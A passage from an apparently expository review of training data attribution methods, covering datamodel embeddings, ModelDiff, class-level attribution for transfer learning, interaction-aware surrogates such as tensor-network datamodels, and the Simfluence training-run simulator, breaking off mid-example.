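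### Clustering the test images

To group images by their embeddings, Ilyas and colleagues first calculate a similarity for each pair:

similarity = e^(−‖v − w‖² / 2s²)

Here v and w are the two embeddings, ‖v − w‖ is the distance between them, and s sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1, and distant ones have a similarity close to 0. The similarities define a graph in which every pair of images is linked, with stronger links between more similar images. Spectral clustering divides this graph into a chosen number of groups while keeping the links between groups as weak as possible. It calculates a few coordinates for each image from the links, then groups images with nearby coordinates.

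The researchers applied this to the CIFAR-10 test images, using datamodels fitted at α = 20% and 100 clusters. For each class, they displayed six random images from each of the tightest clusters. Images in the same cluster seemed to share distinctive visual features that the class labels do not record.

This is suggestive, but the algorithm returns 100 clusters whether or not the data contain 100 natural groups. The researchers also chose the tightest clusters to display and judged them by eye, so the pictures don't show how coherent a typical cluster is.

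### Principal components

Clustering puts each image in a single group, although a photograph could belong to one group by its pose and another by its background. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows for this by finding the directions, or components, along which a set of vectors varies most and giving each vector a score, or projection, on every one. For datamodel embeddings, each component is a list of 50,000 numbers, one per training image.

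Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels at α = 50%, scaled every embedding to length 1, and calculated the components from the embeddings of the training images. They then looked at the images with the highest and lowest projections on each component. Images at the same end shared a visible feature, such as a similar pose and color composition, and the feature was the same in training and test images. The two ends of a component showed either different classes with a feature in common or one class with and without a feature.

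The researchers suggest that such a component reflects a trade-off in which some training images help on one group of targets and hurt on another. For example, photographs of brown horses might help networks recognize other brown horses but make them misclassify brown deer.

### Extra dimensions: structure or noise

A more common way to represent an image is by the features a trained network computes just before its final layer. For a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 training images, ten components explained 90% of the variation in these features (a figure caption in the paper gives 95%). For datamodel embeddings, 500 components explained only half of the variation. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that datamodel embeddings are the richer representation. They also report that the components of the network's features stopped looking coherent after about the tenth, while the 76th component of the datamodel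 embeddings still looked coherent.

Some of this difference probably comes from the setup. The ResNet-18 has only 512 features, so 512 directions would explain all of their variation, while a datamodel embedding can vary in up to 50,000. The network was also trained on these images to separate ten classes, which takes only about ten directions, while the datamodel of a training image uses only networks that were not trained on that image.

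Estimation noise could also account for some of the extra dimensions. Random errors in 50,000 weights spread in every direction, so it takes more directions to explain the total variation. But noise can't account for all of the extra dimensions. If the embeddings consisted entirely of independent errors of equal size, the top 500 directions would explain only about 4% of the variation.

However, the errors aren't independent across targets, because all the datamodels are estimated from the same pool of networks. The shared errors could produce a component that looks like a real group of similar images. Finding the same feature in training and test images doesn't rule this out, since the datamodels for both come from that pool.

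A direct check would be to fit datamodels to two separate pools of networks and count the components that appear in both. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) ran a related check on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with 4,795 training images. Datamodels fitted to 5,000 networks had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with those fitted to 50,000, and the top ten components explained similar shares of the variation in both. This suggests that the leading components are stable, although some of the agreement would be automatic if the 5,000 networks were among the 50,000. It is little evidence about whether the hundreds of smaller components that account for the high dimension on CIFAR-10 are stable too.

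### Removing the images behind a component

Retraining is a better test of whether a particular component is real. Ilyas and colleagues randomly chose three of the top 50 components. For each, they deleted the training images with the largest positive coordinates and retrained, then did the same for the most negative coordinates. They measured the change in average margin on the 100 test images with the highest projections on the component, the 100 with the lowest, and the whole test set.

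Deleting the images with positive coordinates lowered the margins of the first 100 test images and raised those of the other 100. Deleting the images with negative coordinates did the opposite. Larger deletions had larger effects, and the datamodels predicted them accurately. The paper's main text describes the effects as changes in accuracy, but the experiment measured margins, which can change even when predictions stay the same.

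The retrained networks played no part in fitting the datamodels, so shared estimation errors can't fully explain these three components. The average margin over the whole test set barely changed, which the researchers take as evidence that different components affect different images. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because the two groups of 100 make up only 2% of the test set and their margins moved in opposite directions.

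The experiment also doesn't test whether networks use the features a person sees in the images. Suppose someone describes a group of test images as "red cars on grass". Deleting the training images that the component identifies would lower the group's margins even if networks ignored both the color and the grass. Testing the description requires changing those features themselves.

### Comparing two learning algorithms

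ModelDiff, the method of Shah and colleagues, includes such a test. It looks for features that one learning algorithm uses and another does not, when both train on the same data. The algorithms might differ in their optimizer settings, for example, or in whether the network starts from pretrained weights. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fit a datamodel to every test image under each algorithm.
2. Divide each datamodel's weights by their overall length, so that every vector has length 1.
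3. For each test image, subtract from its first vector, a, the part that its second vector, b, explains. The remainder is the residual, a − (a·b)b, where a·b is the cosine similarity of the two.
4. Run PCA on the residuals of all test images.
5. For each leading component, look at the test images whose residuals align with it most closely, and name a feature that they share.
6. Add that feature to other test images and measure how much it changes the predictions of networks trained with each algorithm.

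For example, suppose a photograph shows a spider on a web and there are only two training images, one showing mostly a web and the other mostly a spider's body. Under the first algorithm, the normalized weights are 0.8 on the web image and 0.6 on the body image, and under the second they are 0 and 1. The cosine similarity is 0.6, so the residual is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0), which represents the first algorithm's reliance on the web. Swapping the two algorithms gives the features that only the second one uses.

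The subtraction in step 3 makes sense only because each coordinate of a datamodel embedding refers to the same training image, whichever algorithm produced the embedding. The internal features of two networks don't match up this way. The 37th feature in one network usually has nothing to do with the 37th in another, and researchers disagree about how best to align them. Comparing datamodel embeddings needs no alignment, and it also works for models such as decision trees that have no internal features. It does require both algorithms to use the same training set.

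Before naming anything, Shah and colleagues check that each component explains much more variation in one algorithm's datamodels than in the other's. They calculate

Δ(u) = ‖Θ₁u‖² − ‖Θ₂u‖²

where u is the component and each Θ is a table with one datamodel per row. To interpret this, suppose we change every training image's chance of inclusion from 1/2 to (1 + uᵢ)/2. If the datamodels predict outputs exactly, each target's output changes by half the product of its weights with u. Squaring these changes and adding them up over the test images gives ‖Θu‖²/4, so a positive Δ(u) means that the first algorithm is more sensitive to the change. (The paper omits the factor of 4, which doesn't affect the comparison.) For normalized datamodels, the formula compares relative changes instead of actual ones.

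In all three of the paper's comparisons, the top five or six components passed this check. But each algorithm has its own pool of networks, so a component that came only from estimation errors shared within one pool could also pass. The last step gives independent evidence, because it measures how the networks respond to altered images and doesn't use the datamodels.

### Spider webs, yellow birds and truck cabins

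The first comparison was between training with and without data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips images. Shah and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on Living17, a set of photographs of 17 kinds of animals. Their average accuracy was 89% with augmentation and about 81% without it. One component picked out spiders on webs, and another picked out salamanders with yellow and black spots.

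The next comparison used Waterbirds, a dataset for telling landbirds from waterbirds. ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet reached 89% accuracy, compared with about 64% for networks trained from scratch. The components picked out yellow landbirds and landbirds with human faces in the background.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers compared two optimizer settings. A high learning rate with small batches, which makes training noisier, gave 93% accuracy, while a low learning rate with large batches gave 89%. In this comparison, the components picked out dogs with black-and-white coats and trucks seen from the front.

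The researchers then added each suspected feature to test images from every class and averaged the change in confidence over 500 networks per algorithm. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Added to the image | Confidence in | Algorithm expected to react | Other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | +11 (with augmentation) | +1 |
| Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14 (with augmentation) | +2 |
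| Yellow square | Landbird | +12 (from scratch) | −4 |
| Human face | Landbird | +4 (pretrained) | −1 |
| Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14 (less noisy training) | +9 |
| Two high-contrast rectangles | Truck | +7 (less noisy training) | +2 |

The paper gives the effect of the spider web as 11, 13 and 15 points in different places, perhaps because some figures refer to stronger patterns. The direction of the effect is the same throughout, and stronger or larger patterns widened the gap between the two algorithms in every case. Pretrained ResNet-18 networks also reacted to faces but not to yellow squares, so those two results don't depend on one architecture.

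The evidence is stronger for some features than for others. The yellow square raised confidence under one algorithm and lowered it under the other, which clearly separates them. The black-and-white patch raised confidence in "dog" a lot under both, so the two algorithms differ only in how much they rely on it. The face had a small effect.

Some of the differences may also arise because networks with 64% accuracy are more easily swayed by any added patch than networks with 89% accuracy. Testing a blue square as well as a yellow one would help show whether the color matters.

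### Naming the feature

Step 5 is the first that needs a person, who looks at a group of test images chosen by the computer and decides what they have in common. Shah and colleagues made this easier by placing each group next to random images from the same class. For example, every picture in one group of spider images had a web, while most random spider pictures did not.

They found the dogs harder to interpret because CIFAR-10 images are so small. They therefore looked for training images whose weights on this group differed most between the two algorithms. These included black-and-white objects from other classes, which influenced predictions on the dogs only when training was less noisy. These objects suggested the black-and-white patch as the feature.

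CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space, can also be used to find names for the groups. The researchers used it to compare the images in each Waterbirds group with about 20,000 common English words, and kept the words that fit the group much better than the dataset as a whole. The words for one group included "yellow", "lemon" and "sulphur". The words for the other included "florists", "faces" and "counselors", and a person still had to pick "faces" as the feature to test.

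The image-editing test can show that a proposed name is wrong, since adding an irrelevant pattern should affect both algorithms about equally. A successful test shows that the added pattern affects the two algorithms differently, but the component may also have captured other things, and networks may rely on the pattern less heavily in ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues report two groups for each comparison, and all six names passed, but we can't tell from this how often a name would fail if someone tested every leading component.

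Some human judgment is unavoidable because the paper's formal definition of a distinguishing change is too broad. An invisible pixel pattern designed to fool one set of networks would meet the definition but teach us nothing. The researchers therefore also require that a feature occur naturally in the data and mean something to people.

One could compare the two algorithms more simply by looking for test images on which they disagree. To see whether ModelDiff adds anything to this, Shah and colleagues reran it using only images for which both algorithms' most common prediction was the same. Five of the six components barely changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.977 to the originals. The similarity was 0.740 for the component with human faces. So most of the differences in how the algorithms use training data were present even on images where their usual predictions matched.

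Averaging the cosine similarity between two algorithms' datamodel embeddings over the test images gives an overall measure of how similar the algorithms are. On Waterbirds, ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet were more similar to ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet than to ResNet-50s trained from scratch. *Small-to-Large Generalization* compared ResNets of very different widths and found that, for the targets it displays, the training images with the largest positive and negative weights were mostly the same across widths.

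Shah and colleagues trained 440,000 networks for these comparisons: 120,000 per algorithm on Living17 and 50,000 per algorithm on each of the other two datasets.

### Whole classes as the units

The number of networks can be much smaller if each coordinate stands for a group of training images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* to study transfer learning, in which a network trains on a large source dataset and then adapts to a smaller target task. Their source was ImageNet, and they included or left out whole classes. They trained 7,540 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random 500 of the 1,000 classes, and adapted every network to the target tasks.

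They estimated each class's influence on each target image with Feldman and Zhang's with-and-without comparison, using confidence in the correct label as the output. Removing one class at a time would have shown little, because ImageNet has over 100 dog breeds and losing one hardly matters. They also fitted linear datamodels to the same networks, and these ranked the classes about as well as the comparison did.

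The ImageNet classes that helped most on CIFAR-10, such as tailed frogs and sorrel horses, were closely related to CIFAR-10's own classes. Others, including bookshops and jigsaw puzzles, lowered accuracy overall. The researchers removed increasing numbers of the most harmful classes, retrained on the rest of ImageNet, and then adapted the model to each target task by retraining only its final layer. The table shows five of the eleven tasks. The hand-picked sets contain only ImageNet classes related to the target classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning.

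| Target task | All of ImageNet | Without the most harmful classes | Hand-picked classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 83.41% | 87.59% | 87.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.16% | 83.64% | 75.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.37% | 61.46% | 55.21% |
| Cars | 39.55% | 40.59% | 21.71% |
| Flowers | 82.92% | 82.89% | – |

The other six tasks gained between 0.3 and 1.2 points. Each gain is the best result from trying different numbers of removed classes, so picking the highest may account for some of the smaller gains. On Caltech-101, for instance, the gain was 0.34 points, while accuracy with all of ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.79 between runs. The gains on Pets and CIFAR-10 are far too large to be explained this way.

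The method ranks the classes and the gains are measured by retraining, so they don't depend on anyone recognizing a pattern in pictures. The rankings also worked fairly well for choosing which classes to leave out when training a ResNet-50. But the ranking for CIFAR-10 was much less useful for other target tasks, so each task needs its own ranking.

The class labels can also suggest names for groups in the target dataset, though people still judge by eye whether a name fits. CIFAR-10 has no label for ostriches, but ImageNet does, and the CIFAR-10 birds that benefited most from the ostrich class looked like ostriches. Some groups shared only a shape or a color with the source class. The images helped most by starfish pictures had a similar shape, and those that depended on pictures of rapeseed fields were yellow-green.

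Jain and colleagues also tried to correct individual mistakes. Networks often misclassified one CIFAR-10 image of a dog as a horse, but did so less often after the researchers removed the "sorrel horse" class from ImageNet. The researchers also tested 26 of the 30 class-image pairs with the most harmful estimated influence. After they removed the class, networks classified the image correctly more often in 16 pairs, less often in 9 and equally often in one. With only 20 training runs per condition, this split could easily arise by chance. Removing a class also removes useful training data, and that loss may outweigh the benefit for a particular image.

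Adding networks improved predictions for new sets of classes and reduced the share of apparently important classes that were only noise. Both were still improving at 6,000 networks, the full pool. Estimating the influence of individual ImageNet images took far more training. The researchers used 71,828 networks and a lasso, which gave clearer results than the with-and-without comparison.

### Groups without labels, and language models

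A group found by PCA can be used without anyone naming it. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) tries to improve a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst by removing the training examples that lower its accuracy on that group. This normally requires group labels for a validation set. A variant called AUTO-D3M instead assigns provisional group labels by projecting the validation images' attribution vectors onto their top principal component. Accuracy on the true groups after retraining shows whether the provisional labels were useful.

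*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) looks for groups of test examples that a model gets wrong for the same reason. The method uses influence functions to represent each example by how the training data affect the model's prediction on it, which avoids retraining, and then groups the examples with k-means clustering. It found such groups better than earlier methods did on two benchmarks. As with the CIFAR-10 clusters, to fix the model, someone still has to work out what the examples in a group have in common.

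*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) studies language models and starts from the training documents instead of the test examples. It calculates each document's gradient, the change to the model's parameters that training on that document would favor, and breaks these gradients into 500 shared components, or "atoms". The most coherent atoms corresponded to recognizable behaviors, such as arithmetic or refusing a request.

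Rosser tested atoms by adding them to the model's parameters or subtracting them. One atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and another reduced refusals from 50% to zero. These results show that the atoms control behavior, but showing that the model learned the behavior from the associated documents would require retraining it without them.

Datamodel embeddings are also inconvenient when the data keep changing. Each new training example adds a coordinate to every embedding, and estimating the new weights requires retraining more models. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) avoids this by training an encoder, a model that maps a text directly to an embedding, so it can represent texts outside the original collection. However, the coordinates of these embeddings don't correspond to particular training examples, so comparing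 two targets' embeddings doesn't show which training examples influence both.

Even when coordinates stand for the same examples, how they are estimated matters. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that embeddings from different estimation techniques are easy to compare because they have the same coordinates. But in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared language-model attribution methods based on gradients, internal states and surface similarity, and found low correlations between their scores for the same training data. If someone used a different estimator for each algorithm in ModelDiff, the residuals could reflect the estimators instead of the algorithms.

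## Surrogates that include interactions between training groups

Suppose one document says that Anna lives next door to Ben, and another says that Ben lives in Leeds. A language model can learn from them where Anna lives only if its training data include both. If z₁ and z₂ are the documents' entries in the inclusion vector, the output is z₁z₂, which is 1 if the model can answer and 0 if it can't. Suppose instead that two newspapers report that Anna lives in Leeds. Either report is enough, as with the two frog photographs, so the output is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂.

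A linear datamodel gives each document one fixed weight, so it can't capture cases where the effect of adding one document depends on whether another is present.

| Case | Effect of adding document 1 when 2 is absent | Effect when 2 is present | Linear weight at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed together | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Substitutes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best linear fits have the same weights in both cases and differ only in their intercepts, which are −0.25 and 0.25. The weights therefore don't show whether deleting one document would destroy the answer or change nothing.

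### The full expansion

To represent such cases exactly, one can add products of the entries. For d training groups, any function of the inclusion vector has exactly one expansion of this form:

v(z) = c₀ + Σ cᵢzᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + … + c₁₂…_d · z₁z₂…z_d

With all other groups absent, the coefficient of a pair is the output with both groups, minus the output with only the first, minus the output with only the second, plus the output with neither. It is 1 for the two documents that a model needs together and −1 for the two substitutes. Unlike Fourier coefficients, these coefficients don't depend on how often the random subsets include each group.

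The expansion has one term for every possible set of groups, so d groups give 2^d terms. With 24 groups, that is 16,777,216 terms, and estimating them all separately would require training on every subset. When the units are single images, even the pairs are too numerous to estimate. Researchers who study interactions therefore mostly use larger units, such as all the examples from one source or task, and restrict the expansion.

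### Pairwise and cubic regression

The simplest restriction is to drop all terms above a certain size. With 24 groups, a quadratic regression, which keeps single groups and pairs, has 301 coefficients. A cubic regression adds triples and has 2,325. If there are fewer retrained models than coefficients, many fits match the data perfectly, so the regression needs a penalty such as ridge. Another option is orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the term that best matches the remaining error.

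These methods work well if the important interactions involve few groups. They leave out larger ones completely, however strong they are.

### Kernel surrogates

A kernel surrogate predicts the output for a new subset from the outputs for similar subsets. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures the similarity of two subsets as

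k(a, b) = e^(−γh)

where h is the number of groups that are in one subset but not the other, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls. The prediction for a subset s is a weighted sum of its similarities to the m observed subsets:

g(s) = θ₁k(s₁, s) + … + θₘk(sₘ, s), with θ = (K + λI)⁻¹F

Here K is the table of similarities between the observed subsets, F is the list of their outputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a ridge penalty. The number of weights equals the number of observed subsets, regardless of how many interactions are possible.

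The paper proves that this form can match any function exactly, given the output for every subset. Accuracy with only a few subsets isn't guaranteed and depends on how the kernel weights interactions. The RBF kernel is a product of one factor per group, so it includes interactions of every size but gives small ones more weight. With 50 groups and the paper's default of γ = 1/50, each extra group in an interaction reduces its weight in the kernel by a factor of about 100.

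The paper also avoids retraining a model on every subset. It assumes that a model's outputs change in proportion to its parameters as long as they stay near their starting values, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the starting model's output and gradient for each example, once.
2. For each random subset, find the change in parameters that would minimize the loss on the selected groups if the proportionality held exactly.
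3. Use this change to estimate the output on the test examples.
4. Fit the kernel surrogate to these estimated outputs.

For a classifier, step 2 is a logistic regression with the gradients as features. A random projection first compresses the gradients, so each regression takes seconds. The approximation's average error was between 0.43% and 2.40% on four tasks, although the abstract gives "less than 2%". The approximation works better for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, which moves the parameters much further.

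The comparison of attribution methods uses the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between the outputs predicted for random training subsets and the actual outputs of models trained on those subsets. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.12 |
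| A quadratic formula, modulo 97 | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.08 |
| Movie-review sentiment, examples in the prompt | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Coin-flip puzzles, examples in the prompt | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.01 |
| Robot manipulation, ten tasks | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |

The kernel surrogate scored higher every time, but several of the gaps are about as large as the variation between runs. The arithmetic results are especially uncertain because the researchers sampled only 50 subsets and fitted the surrogates to 40 of them. In the two prompt tasks, the language model isn't trained, and a "subset" is the set of examples in its prompt.

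Interactions may not account for all of the improvement either. In a separate comparison on modular arithmetic, the linear surrogate had an error of 4.6 and the RBF kernel had an error of 1.5. A polynomial kernel of degree one, which also produces a linear function, had an error of 2.2. Most of the improvement therefore did not require interactions, and probably came from the penalty included in the kernel fits.

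Researchers usually calculate the LDS by giving each example a score and adding up the scores of the examples in a subset, which discards interactions even if the surrogate has learned them. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* illustrates this with four groups, where a model succeeds if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group's Shapley value is 1/4, so the scores of any two groups add up to 1/2, even though a model trained on two groups succeeds with four of the six possible pairs and fails with the other two. In the paper's experiment with eight training groups, an RBF surrogate's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.386 for sums of its Shapley values.

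### Tensor-network datamodels

Tensor-network datamodels allow interactions among any number of training groups but assume these interactions follow a simple pattern. They treat the model's outputs for all 2^d subsets of d groups as the entries of a tensor, a table with d dimensions and two positions along each (group present or absent).

The interaction degree is the size of the largest group of entries with a nonzero coefficient in the expansion. A linear datamodel has degree at most one, and a quadratic datamodel at most two.

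The other measure, CP rank, is the smallest number R of products needed to write the function as

v(z) = Σᵣ (αᵣ₁ + βᵣ₁z₁)(αᵣ₂ + βᵣ₂z₂) … (αᵣ_d + βᵣ_dz_d)

where r runs from 1 to R. Consider a question that a model can answer only if all d groups are present. The output is z₁z₂…z_d, which has degree d because it contains a d-way interaction. But it has rank one, since a single product with every α equal to 0 and every β equal to 1 reproduces it. With 24 groups, this takes 48 numbers, whereas a polynomial regression would have to include all 16.8 million terms to reach the one that matters.

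Substitutes are almost as simple. If any one of k groups is enough, the output is 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − z_k), which has degree k but rank two. Low degree doesn't guarantee low rank, since the sum z₁ + z₂ + … + z_d has degree one and rank d. This matters less in practice than it seems, because two products can approximate the sum as closely as one likes.

The paper calls a surrogate of this form TNDM-CP. Its other main surrogate, TNDM-TT, uses a tensor train, which puts the groups in a fixed order and gives each group two small matrices, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. Multiplying the matching matrices in order produces the prediction. The running product can record, for example, whether an earlier group has supplied a required fact. If groups that supply the same fact are next to each other, two-by-two matrices are enough, however many facts a question requires.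 If the order separates these groups, the matrices may need to be larger.

Either surrogate is fitted by minimizing the squared error on the observed subsets, with the rank chosen on held-out subsets. Unlike in ridge regression, the result can depend on the starting values. But averages are easy to calculate from the fitted function because each product is linear in each entry of z. Replacing every entry with p gives the average prediction when subsets include each group independently with probability p. Similar calculations give Shapley values and interactions without going through every subset.

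### Results with 24 training groups

The paper's main test is the 24-group reasoning task mentioned earlier, in which small transformers add three numbers in sequence, modulo 31. Special tokens stand for the numbers, and training groups teach what the tokens mean. In each of ten sequences, two tokens depend on the training subset, and each is taught by three interchangeable groups. A model therefore needs at least one group from each trio to answer correctly. The ideal function has degree six and CP rank four. A TNDM-CP surrogate of that rank has 192 parameters, while a cubic regression has 2,325 coefficients and still leaves out the six-way interaction.

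The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on each of 1,024 random subsets, about 0.006% of all possible subsets, and measured the log probability of the correct final answer. They tested the surrogates on 256 other subsets. The normalized error below is the squared error divided by the variance of the outputs, so always predicting the average gives an error of about 1. The last column gives the typical log-probability error when predicting the effect of deleting all three groups for one token from the full training set.

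| Surrogate | Normalized error, 512 subsets | Normalized error, 1,024 subsets | Error for deleting a trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Quadratic | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Cubic, ridge | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Cubic, matching pursuit | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| RBF kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| TNDM-CP | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| TNDM-TT | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

If the output were 1 when both tokens had a teacher and 0 otherwise, the lowest possible errors would be roughly 0.60 for a linear surrogate, 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.03 for a cubic one. The linear surrogate's error is already near its limit, but the quadratic and cubic surrogates' errors are far above theirs, probably because these surrogates have too many coefficients to estimate from 1,024 subsets.

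All the surrogates began with a curve fitted to the number of groups in a subset, which helped the linear surrogate. TNDM-TT also had an advantage, because its order of groups could be chosen from a shuffled one and one based on which groups teach the same token. TNDM-CP, which doesn't depend on the order, did almost as well. A tensor form doesn't guarantee a good fit, since a version that combines the groups in a tree had an error of 0.766, worse than the linear surrogate's.

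The last column is a harder test because it uses the full training set, which differs from the random halves used for fitting. Cubic matching pursuit had one of the lower errors on random subsets but the highest error on the full training set. Even TNDM-TT was off by 1.40 on average, or a factor of about four in probability.

### Fine-tuned language models and news articles

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on facts linking five sports to five kinds of music. Each sport and each kind of music had its own group of four documents, which could be included in training or left out. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 88 subsets of the ten groups and measured how much of the variation in held-out outputs each surrogate explained (R²).

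The linear surrogate had an R² of 0.579, a single TNDM-CP surrogate had 0.668, and an ensemble that averaged TNDM-CP surrogates of several ranks had 0.734. The quadratic surrogate had only 0.565, so adding pairwise terms did not help by itself. With ten groups, it has 56 coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from fewer than 88 subsets. Some of the ensemble's gain may come from averaging, since the linear surrogate was a single fit. The results are averages over 15 ways of splitting the same 88 subsets, so they are weak evidence of how the surrogates would compare on a new set of fine-tuned models.

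The results for AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, depended on the experiment. In one, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on all 256 subsets of eight groups and compared the surrogates' estimates of each group's value with the true values. Given 128 of the subsets, TNDM-TT had a relative error of 0.163 for the average effect at p = 0.5, compared with 0.170 for the linear surrogate. The small gain is unsurprising, because the weights of a linear datamodel fitted at p = 0.5 already estimate that effect directly. For Shapley values, the errors were 0.329 and 0.356, but KernelSHAP, a method designed to estimate them, had an error of 0.123. Across all subset budgets, polynomial and RBF surrogates did better than tensor networks.

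In the other experiment, the surrogates predicted the loss of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word frequencies, trained on subsets of ten groups. Including interactions reduced the error substantially here. With 128 subsets, the normalized error was 0.522 for the linear surrogate, 0.131 for the RBF kernel and 0.041 for TNDM-TT. This is probably because each group contained articles on only one topic, with two or three groups per topic. More than half of all possible subsets lack at least one topic, and a classifier trained without a topic does very badly on it. Groups on the same topic can therefore substitute for one another, but the classifier needs at least one group from every topic.

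### Why a linear fit worked on CIFAR-10

These linear errors may seem inconsistent with the correlation of over 0.99 that Ilyas and colleagues found for linear datamodels on CIFAR-10. The experiments differ in several ways, and no study has tested those differences one at a time.

The size of the units probably matters. A random half of CIFAR-10 nearly always contains close to half of the images most similar to a target. The output may depend in a complicated way on how many of those images are included, but almost any smooth curve is close to linear over such a small range. With only three groups per token, a random subset lacks all three one time in eight, and the output then drops sharply.

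One result seems to contradict this, but it may not show any benefit from modeling interactions. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* divided the CIFAR-10 training images at random into 50 groups of 1,000, and reported errors of 4.4 for a linear surrogate and 1.0 for the RBF kernel. Random groups that large are nearly interchangeable, so a surrogate has little to predict. The paper doesn't define its error scale, but the error was also about 1.0 in another test, where γ was so small that the kernel could do little more than predict the average. If the scale is the same, the kernel did little more than that on CIFAR-10 too, and the linear surrogate did worse because it fitted noise.

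Some of the tasks, including the one with 24 groups, were also designed to require combinations of data. That design can't be the whole explanation, because the naive Bayes experiment used ordinary news articles. Another experiment used motion-sensor data grouped by person. With 512 subsets, the linear surrogate's error was 0.405 and TNDM-TT's was 0.151, but with 128 subsets, all the surrogates had errors above 0.67.

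The apparent interactions between sources could also depend on which output is measured. A log probability can't rise above zero, so once a model assigns the correct answer a probability near one, further sources add almost nothing and look like substitutes. Margins have no such limit, and Saunshi and colleagues' argument about log-odds suggests that the sources' effects on margins should be closer to additive. Refitting the surrogates to the same transformers' margins would test this.

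Averaging accounts for some of the difference in the reported numbers. Ilyas and colleagues averaged 100 networks per subset and pooled all the test images, both of which raise the correlation. The 24-group experiment fitted each random seed separately. But averaging can't explain why linear and tensor surrogates differed so much on the same outputs. Random noise would have limited both surrogates, yet TNDM-TT left only 7% of the variance unexplained.

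Interactions also change during training. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* tracked models learning arithmetic from eight groups of examples. For the longest problems, a linear fit left up to 66% of the variance unexplained during training, but about 22% at the end. Two random halves of the long examples reinforced each other around the time the models learned the task, and later became substitutes. In the kernel paper's experiment with the quadratic formula, the LDS of a linear surrogate fell to 0.01 during ordinary training, but stayed roughly constant when the training method kept the curvature of the loss low.

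### Better predictions and better choices of data

A surrogate can be used to choose training data by searching for the subset with the best predicted output. In the 24-group task, the researchers used each surrogate to pick the best three groups for each of the ten sequences, then retrained a model on every choice. With 1,024 subsets, TNDM-TT's choices covered both tokens for eight sequences, no better than the linear surrogate's. TNDM-CP, the RBF kernel and both cubic surrogates succeeded on all ten, as TNDM-TT had with half as many subsets. The test used a single random seed, so a difference of two sequences may be partly due to chance.

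Still, there is reason to expect such failures, because choosing three groups requires the surrogate to extrapolate. The random subsets contained about 12 groups each, and a sample of 1,024 subsets probably included none with three or fewer. A surrogate that is accurate on average can therefore be wrong about subsets this small. Since only the top-ranked choice counts, a less accurate surrogate may still rank a good choice first.

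The robot experiment in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* shows a similar mismatch. The researchers used each method to pick three other tasks to train alongside a target task. The linear surrogate had the second-highest LDS of the seven methods compared, at 0.76. But training with the tasks it selected gave an average reward of 13.1, the lowest of the five methods tested for selection. TRAK had an LDS of only 0.42, yet its selections gave a reward of 15.8. The kernel surrogate was best on both measures, with a reward of 18.8, but rewards varied by 4 to 6 points between runs for all three methods.

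## Simulators that predict a whole training run

An inclusion vector lists the examples a model trained on, but not their order or how often the model saw each one. A training-run simulator is a surrogate that takes the whole sequence of training batches and predicts the loss (how badly the model does) on a target example after every step. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) proposed this for fine-tuning language models. An accurate simulator could predict how the loss would change, and at which step, if the model saw one group of examples before another or saw one example ten times.

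### One update per step

The simulator starts from the target's loss before training, L₀, and applies the same formula at every step t:

Lₜ = α(cₜ) · Lₜ₋₁ + β(cₜ)

Here cₜ is the batch of examples used at step t. Each training example i has a multiplicative effect Aᵢ and an additive effect Bᵢ on the target's loss. The factor α(cₜ) is the sum of Aᵢ over the examples in the batch, and β(cₜ) is the sum of Bᵢ. Each target has its own simulator, with two parameters for each training example.

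Suppose each batch contains one example and the target's loss starts at 4. Example P has A = 0.5 and B = 0.2, and example Q has A = 1 and B = −0.2. The model trains on P, then Q, then P again.

| Step | Example | Calculation | New loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 0.5 × 4.0 + 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | Q | 1 × 2.2 − 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
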